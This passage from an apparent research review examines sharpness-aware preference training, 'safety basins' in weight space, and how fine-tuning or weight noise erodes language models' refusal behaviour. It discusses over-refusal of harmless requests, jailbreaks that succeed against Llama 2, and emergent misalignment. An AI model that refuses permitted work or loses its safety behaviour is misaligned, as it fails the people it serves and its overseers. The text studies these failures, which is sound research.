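All four benchmarks change the prompts but not the correct behaviour, which is still to avoid giving a harmful answer, so they test a diversity shift. A model that had learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous would do as well on them as one that had learned to refuse only harmful requests. To tell the two apart, researchers would need harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

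Yang and colleagues didn't run such a test. They take the higher win rates as evidence that ShaPO doesn't make models overly cautious, but those win rates come from the safety dataset. The omission matters because safety training often makes models reject harmless requests, as Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Just Enough Shifts*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in methods that steer a model's activations, which reduce successful attacks but increase unnecessary refusals. An attack success rate below 1% could mean that a model has good judgment or that it refuses nearly everything. Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same training dataset in *SafeDPO* and reported helpfulness alongside safety, so a broader evaluation was feasible.

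ShaPO's PAC-Bayes bound covers only new comparisons from the training distribution. It doesn't cover new kinds of prompt either, so it guarantees nothing about results on HarmBench or SaladBench.

A second result estimates how far the selected parameters can move before the loss exceeds a safety threshold $\tau$:

$$\delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(\tau - L)}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

If the loss can rise by 0.5 before it reaches the threshold, lowering the largest curvature from 100 to 25 doubles the shortest distance the weights must move to reach it, from 0.1 to 0.2. This distance is relevant to whether safety behaviour persists when someone changes the weights, but not to how the model handles new prompts.

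### When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

The second method addresses a problem in DPO itself. DPO's loss depends on how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a polite refusal 50% of the time, a blunt refusal 30% of the time and a harmful answer 20% of the time. The training data prefers the polite refusal to the blunt one. If training changes these figures to 30%, 5% and 65%, the ratio of polite to blunt refusals rises from 1.7 to 6 and the loss falls, but the model gives the harmful answer more than three times as often.

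This is *likelihood displacement*, also called the squeezing effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced it in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

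Flatness alone would not protect against this, because the loss in the example compares only the two refusals. A model could reach a wide region where that loss is low and still comply with most harmful requests.

Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs whose preferred and rejected answers have similar internal representations. They found that removing those pairs largely prevented it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) develops a related remedy for reinforcement learning, a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

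Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, change the optimizer instead. They analyse a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed, so that training changes only the layer that turns features into logits, the scores for each possible token. Let $e_k$ be the part of the prediction error that lies along direction $k$ in the space of logits, and $\lambda_k$ the curvature in that direction. When training pushes down a rejected token, each update changes this error to approximately

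$$e_k\,\big(1 + a(\lambda_k - r\lambda_k^2)\big)$$

where $a$ depends on the learning rate and $r$ on SAM's search radius. With ordinary gradient descent, $r$ is zero and the error grows fastest where the curvature is high. This growth takes probability away from most tokens and gives it to the one the model already favoured. With $r=0.5$, SAM slows the growth by 20% in a direction with curvature 0.4, but by only 5% in one with curvature 0.1.

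SAM has this effect because its uphill step makes the rejected token more likely before it computes the gradient. This makes the error smaller, so the push against the token is weaker. For a preferred token, the uphill step lowers the probability, so the push toward it is stronger. The analysis treats the two pushes separately and leaves out a weight that multiplies both in the real DPO gradient. That weight also changes at the uphill point, but not by much when $\beta$ is small.

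The prediction held in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. SAM raised the probability of preferred answers, slowed the drop in probability of rejected ones, and stopped the model's most confident answer from gaining probability.

Weakening the push against rejected answers might hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that this push had no clear effect on its in-distribution measure but did affect its out-of-distribution measure later in training. The paper suggests that the push may be part of why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

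### Perturbing only the output layer

Ordinary SAM needs a second pass through the whole model and enough memory to store a perturbation for every parameter. When Luo and colleagues tried it on Pythia-2.8B with two A100 GPUs, they ran out of memory even at a batch size of 1. Their analysis suggested perturbing only the output layer, which takes less computation and memory. In the simplified model, a change to that layer's weights affects the loss only through the logits, so perturbing it is enough to slow the growth of the error.

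Logits-SAM therefore takes the uphill step only in the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. The method reuses the features from the first pass and adds only 2–3% to the training time.

This looks like the opposite of what Singh and colleagues recommended for training language models from scratch. They found that SAM lowered sharpness mostly by making models more confident, and Functional SAM removes the part of the update that does this. The logits are linear in the output layer's weights, so all the curvature within that layer is the kind that confidence can reduce. But Singh and colleagues expected that emphasizing the logits might help in other settings. DPO may be one, because much of its difficulty comes from how it redistributes probability among tokens.

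### Results with Logits-SAM

Luo and colleagues added Logits-SAM to DPO and two related methods, SLiC-HF and CPO. The first two columns of results show how often Pythia-2.8B's answers beat the human-preferred answer in the dataset. The last two show win rates for Mistral-7B on general instruction benchmarks.

| Training method, without → with Logits-SAM | Dialogue | Summaries | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
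|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.4% → 60.5% | 34.8% → 36.6% | 13.1% → 13.9% | 19.0% → 23.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 54.7% → 62.2% | 31.4% → 32.8% | 8.9% → 10.6% | 19.1% → 21.1% |
| CPO | 58.2% → 59.9% | 39.4% → 45.4% | 9.0% → 13.3% | 19.2% → 21.4% |

Logits-SAM did better in all 24 comparisons, including those using other measures from the same tests. Weakening the push against rejected answers didn't seem to hurt performance on the instruction benchmarks, whose prompts are separate from the dataset used to train Mistral-7B.

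The gains depend on the search radius, which Luo and colleagues chose from three values for each method. For DPO on Pythia-2.8B, a radius of 0.0001 improved all four win rates they measured. A radius ten times smaller or larger improved some and worsened others, and a radius of 0.01 lowered all but one of the dialogue and summary scores by 2.6 to 5.5 points. Some of the reported advantage may therefore come from tuning a setting that the baselines didn't have.

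They also repeated the safety test from *Unintentional Unalignment* with a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT. The filtered versions drop the half of the training pairs most likely to cause likelihood displacement.

| Training | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with Logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered data | 84.6% | 78.5% |
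| Filtered data and Logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Logits-SAM and filtering worked better together than either did alone. But all five test rates are multiples of 1/65, which suggests the test set had only 65 prompts. If so, DPO made the model answer one more harmful prompt than before, and Logits-SAM made it refuse three more than DPO did. The problem Logits-SAM is meant to fix barely appeared on these prompts, whereas it had lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 41 points. Like ShaPO's evaluation, this test doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

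### Lower curvature and higher win rates

Yang and colleagues also offer some evidence that sharpness can help to compare finished models. In one of their tables, models with lower Hessian eigenvalues have higher win rates. However, the table contains only four models, which would have this perfect match between the two rankings by chance one time in 24. The win rates also come from the training dataset, so they don't measure performance on other kinds of prompt.

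A more basic problem is that the four models were trained with different objectives, which could affect curvature and win rates separately. One likely way is through the models' confidence. ShaPO produced the largest gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, and a wider gap alone lowers the curvature of the preference loss, as in the one-weight reward model.

Luo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on two copies of Mistral-7B, trained with the same DPO objective to similar training losses. The copy trained with Logits-SAM had a Hessian trace 11% lower and did better on held-out comparisons. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a pattern, though, and in Singh and colleagues' pre-training runs, SAM lowered the trace by about a third but made the model worse.

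To test sharpness as a diagnostic, researchers would need many models trained on the same objective, with similar training losses and score gaps. They could then check whether sharpness in the safety-related parameters predicts both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals on new prompts. Neither study did this, and a developer who already has such prompts can learn more by testing the model on them than by measuring sharpness.

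## Safety behaviour when weights are perturbed

Flattening a preference loss protects safety behaviour only if the loss tracks that behaviour. A more direct approach is to change a trained model's weights and see whether it still refuses harmful requests. The *safety basin* is the region of parameter space around an aligned model in which the model keeps refusing them. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the basin as the set of perturbations that keep the attack success rate below a chosen threshold. Its width therefore depends on the threshold and the test prompts as well as the weights.

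### Random directions

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved a model's weights in steps along a random direction, scaled so that its length in each layer matched the length of that layer's weights. At a distance of $\alpha=0.1$, each layer has moved by a tenth of its weights' length. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful prompts and counted an answer as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase.

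In tests on four families of open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), each model stayed about as safe as the original until its weights were moved past some distance, then lost its safety almost in a single step. General ability seemed to decline more gradually.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate in percent at distance $\alpha$, then

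$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big], \quad \text{using only points where } S(\alpha) < 100$$

Peng and colleagues averaged the score over three random directions. Because the formula leaves out points where safety has failed completely, it measures the depth of the basin more than its width. A model that refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, the same as a model that refuses everything up to 0.5. They describe the score as an average depth and suggest adding a separate measure of width.

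They also proposed using VISAGE to predict how well safety survives fine-tuning, but the evidence was weak. Llama 2 had a VISAGE score of 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 85% of 520 harmful prompts and Vicuna to 89%. Safety collapsed in both, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The same Vicuna model also scores 77.4 elsewhere in the paper, so differences of a few points may mean little.

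Later researchers mostly used the score as a measuring tool. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare methods for repairing safety, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses it to track the loss of alignment, averaging over 100 directions instead of three.

There is less support for the basin's sharp edge. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added three increasing levels of noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 11.0%, 15.3% and 22.3% according to one judge, and from 10.7% to 14.7%, 15.7% and 16.7% according to another. Neither series has an initial flat stretch or a sudden jump. The two studies used different prompts, judges and noise scales, any of which could explain the difference.

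Liu and colleagues also found that rounding the weights to four bits raised the second judge's figure to 21.0%, more than any of the noise levels did, even though rounding did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Rounding may therefore be worse for safety than a random displacement that does the same general damage.

### Most directions and the worst direction

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the work to other abilities and other kinds of direction. Their *most-case* landscape shows what happens when the weights move in a random direction, and they found that nearly all random directions give much the same result. Their *worst-case* landscape follows the most damaging direction an optimizer can find.

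In the most-case landscape, abilities had basins too. Adding random noise of 0.001 to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B left its safety score at 100%, and noise of 0.0015 left its mathematics and general knowledge scores unchanged. Its coding score fell from 88% to 45% at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters barely had one, and the basins of a 32-billion-parameter model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion model.

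This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, who thought the basin shape was unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies measured ability. When they measured the probability of correct answers instead of counting successes, they also found a smooth landscape. A model that always picks its most likely answer will refuse whether the probability of refusal is 99% or 60%, so its behaviour can stay the same while that probability steadily falls. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than this threshold effect, because noise changed the wording of refusals without turning them into compliance, though their example of this uses a single prompt.

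The worst-case landscape looked completely different. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried, in every model.

### What basin width guarantees

Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee from an average-case view, which looks at the model's mean score when every weight receives random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If this mean is $p$ before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, then the mean afterwards is at least

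$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any fine-tuning data, harmful or not, and a wider basin allows a larger $\sigma$. Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, it covers the noisy model and not the one that developers would normally deploy.

The guarantee covers only a tiny region. With $\sigma=0.003$ and a mean safety score of 90%, the guaranteed score falls to 61% after the weights move by 0.003 and to 2% after they move by 0.01. One ordinary fine-tuning run moved Qwen2.5-7B by 3.14. Yet noise of 0.003 in each of seven billion weights has a total length of about 251. The basin is this wide only because the noise is spread over all those directions, while the guarantee has to hold even if fine-tuning moves the weights entirely in the worst direction.

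Chen and colleagues observe that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance well under 251 and conclude that it stays inside the basin. But a run on harmful data moved the weights by only 0.071, and they report that safety collapses quickly along that kind of direction, so the distance moved can't show that a change is safe.

Widening the basin seems to help behaviour persist. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with random noise in its weights, then fine-tuned it normally on instructions. Its loss on the kind of text it was first trained on rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained without noise. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on safety by following ordinary safety training with a few steps that used only the loss at randomly perturbed weights, which lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood. With both weights and internal signals rounded to four bits,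 the attack success rate fell from 25.0% to 17.7% according to one judge, while the unrounded model's rate stayed at 5.7%. In a similar test, ten of these steps worked better than ten more steps of ordinary training.

### A few fragile directions

A model can tolerate large random changes to its weights and still be fragile, because a random change hardly moves it in any particular direction. Suppose safety depends on 100 of Qwen's seven billion directions. Random noise of length 251 moves the model by only 0.003 in each, or about 0.03 in all 100 combined. A fine-tuning run of length 0.071 that lay entirely within those 100 directions would move the model more than twice as far in them.

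*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's safety can depend heavily on a small fraction of its individual weights. Adding noise to a random 1% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model changed its attack success rate from 15.3% to 15.6%. Adding noise to the 1% that the paper identified as most important for safety raised it to 59.1%. Results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter version, so the wider basins in larger models don't seem to remove these weak points.

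Yang and colleagues measured how the width of the basin depends on direction. Their *alignment direction* runs from a base model's weights to those of its safety-trained version. Their *harmful direction* is the change that fine-tuning on harmful data produces. The table gives the largest relative perturbation that each model tolerated before it became unsafe:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
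|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues infer that perpendicular movement endangers safety, and their training method, AsFT, penalizes it. This inference is too broad, because their own measurements show that random directions are also nearly perpendicular, and models tolerate these fairly well.

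AsFT nevertheless reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% when Llama 2 was fine-tuned on data containing up to 20% harmful examples, without lowering accuracy on the new task. Some of this benefit may come from keeping the weights closer to where they started, because most possible movement is perpendicular to any given direction.

### How fine-tuning could find them

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety, even though fine-tuning on an unrelated task would almost never reach the fragile directions if it moved the weights at random. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on curvature.

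They assume that the model starts out perfectly aligned and that its safety is sensitive to only a few directions. They also assume that the gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss initially has almost no component in those directions. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is a straight path that misses the sensitive directions. The second describes how the path bends, and it can point into them even when the first does not. Springer and colleagues call this *curvature coupling*.

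Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as $t^2$. The loss of safety grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$. If $\gamma$ is the coupling strength, weighted by how sensitive safety is to each direction, the predicted loss is about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Training for twice as long makes the predicted loss 16 times larger, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden failure.

These conditions are not enough to make the loss of alignment inevitable, although Springer and colleagues say they are. Suppose a model has an ordinary parameter $x$ and a sensitive one $y$, and fine-tuning follows the path $x=t$, $y=t^2/2$. If the loss of safety is $50y^2$, it grows as $12.5t^4$, as the theory predicts. If it is $50(y-x^2/2)^2$, the curvature at the starting point is the same, but the loss stays at zero because the safe region curves the same way as the path. The result therefore needs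 a further assumption about how the sensitive directions change as training moves away from the start.

The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues first confirmed that safe answers are sensitive mainly to weight changes in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, datasets that caused more harm generally produced more overlap. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. The researchers didn't measure the coupling or check whether harm grew with the fourth power of training time. Two LoRA runs on harmless data left a Llama model as safe as before, which counts against the claim that fine-tuning inevitably reduces safety.

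### Changing the weights and changing the situation

All of these tests change the weights and keep the prompts the same, whereas a new situation does the reverse. A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to the other.

A model might refuse a request when the score $w_k k + w_h h$ is above 0.5, where $k$ is 1 if the request contains an alarming word, $h$ is 1 if it is harmful, and both are otherwise 0. Every test prompt is harmful and contains an alarming word, so its score is $w_k + w_h$. Suppose one model has weights (1, 0), so it responds only to alarming words, and another has weights (0, 1), so it responds only to harm. The same change to both models' weights shifts their test scores equally, so their safety basins are identical. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 in each weight makes either model answer a given test prompt 12% of the time. But the first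 model answers every harmful request that avoids alarming words and refuses harmless requests that contain them.

Peng and colleagues found that the basin depends heavily on the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that chatbots usually receive before the user's message. In an early Mistral model, with the same unperturbed weights each time, removing the system prompt reduced the VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8, while replacing it with Llama 2's raised the score to 85.7.

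Perturbing a model's weights can help it resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Of six jailbreaks known to work on Llama 2, four succeeded against the unperturbed model, even though its weights were in the middle of a basin where it was safe against ordinary harmful prompts. Some slightly perturbed versions resisted them better. The jailbreaks probably depended on the exact weights, so noise that would normally threaten safety disrupted the attacks. Six prompts are too few to say how common this is.

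### How a link could work

Robustness to changes in a model's weights is mathematically connected to robustness to small changes in wording. A language model first looks up each token in a table of numbers, which is part of its weights. Replacing one token with another throughout a prompt has the same effect as keeping the prompt and overwriting the first token's row in the table with the second's. A refusal that survives that change to the weights will therefore also survive the change in wording.

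Chen and colleagues use this to extend their guarantee to new prompts, replacing the fine-tuning distance with the distance between the old and new rows. The guarantee is still just as narrow. With noise of 0.003 and a mean safety score of 90%, the combined distance must be below about 0.004 to keep the guaranteed score above 50%. They acknowledge that few substitutions are this small. Some are, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that change how the text divides into tokens.

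A looser version of the argument could extend to new situations. A wide basin may mean that the model refuses by a large margin. If so, it would still refuse in a new situation that shifts its internal signals only a little. This would help if the situation still triggered whatever the model relies on to recognize harm, but not if the model responds only to alarming words, because a politely worded harmful request would lack them.

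Some evidence also suggests that changes to weights and changes to activations are not interchangeable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes fine-tuning that normally made a model broadly misaligned. Blocking a small set of directions in the model's activations during training prevented this, but blocking weight updates along the same directions made no difference, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different parts of the model and the activation block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

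To show that basin width predicts values in new situations, researchers would need models that look alike on familiar prompts but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Such models may be hard to produce, since Zhang and colleagues found no clearly better-behaved model when they varied the learning-rate schedule. A better starting point is Baines and colleagues' pair of shipping models, which looked alike in ordinary chat but behaved very differently when their charter conflicted with profit.

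Researchers could measure both models' basins on only the ordinary chat questions, then repeat the comparison across many such pairs with different values and random seeds. If the model that kept to its charter usually had the wider basin, even after matching the pairs for confidence, basin width would contain information about values that ordinary tests miss. Researchers could also widen the less faithful model's basin by training it with noise on the same data. If it then followed the charter more often when the charter conflicted with profit, that would be evidence that basin width affects which value a model learns, as well as how firmly it holds that value.
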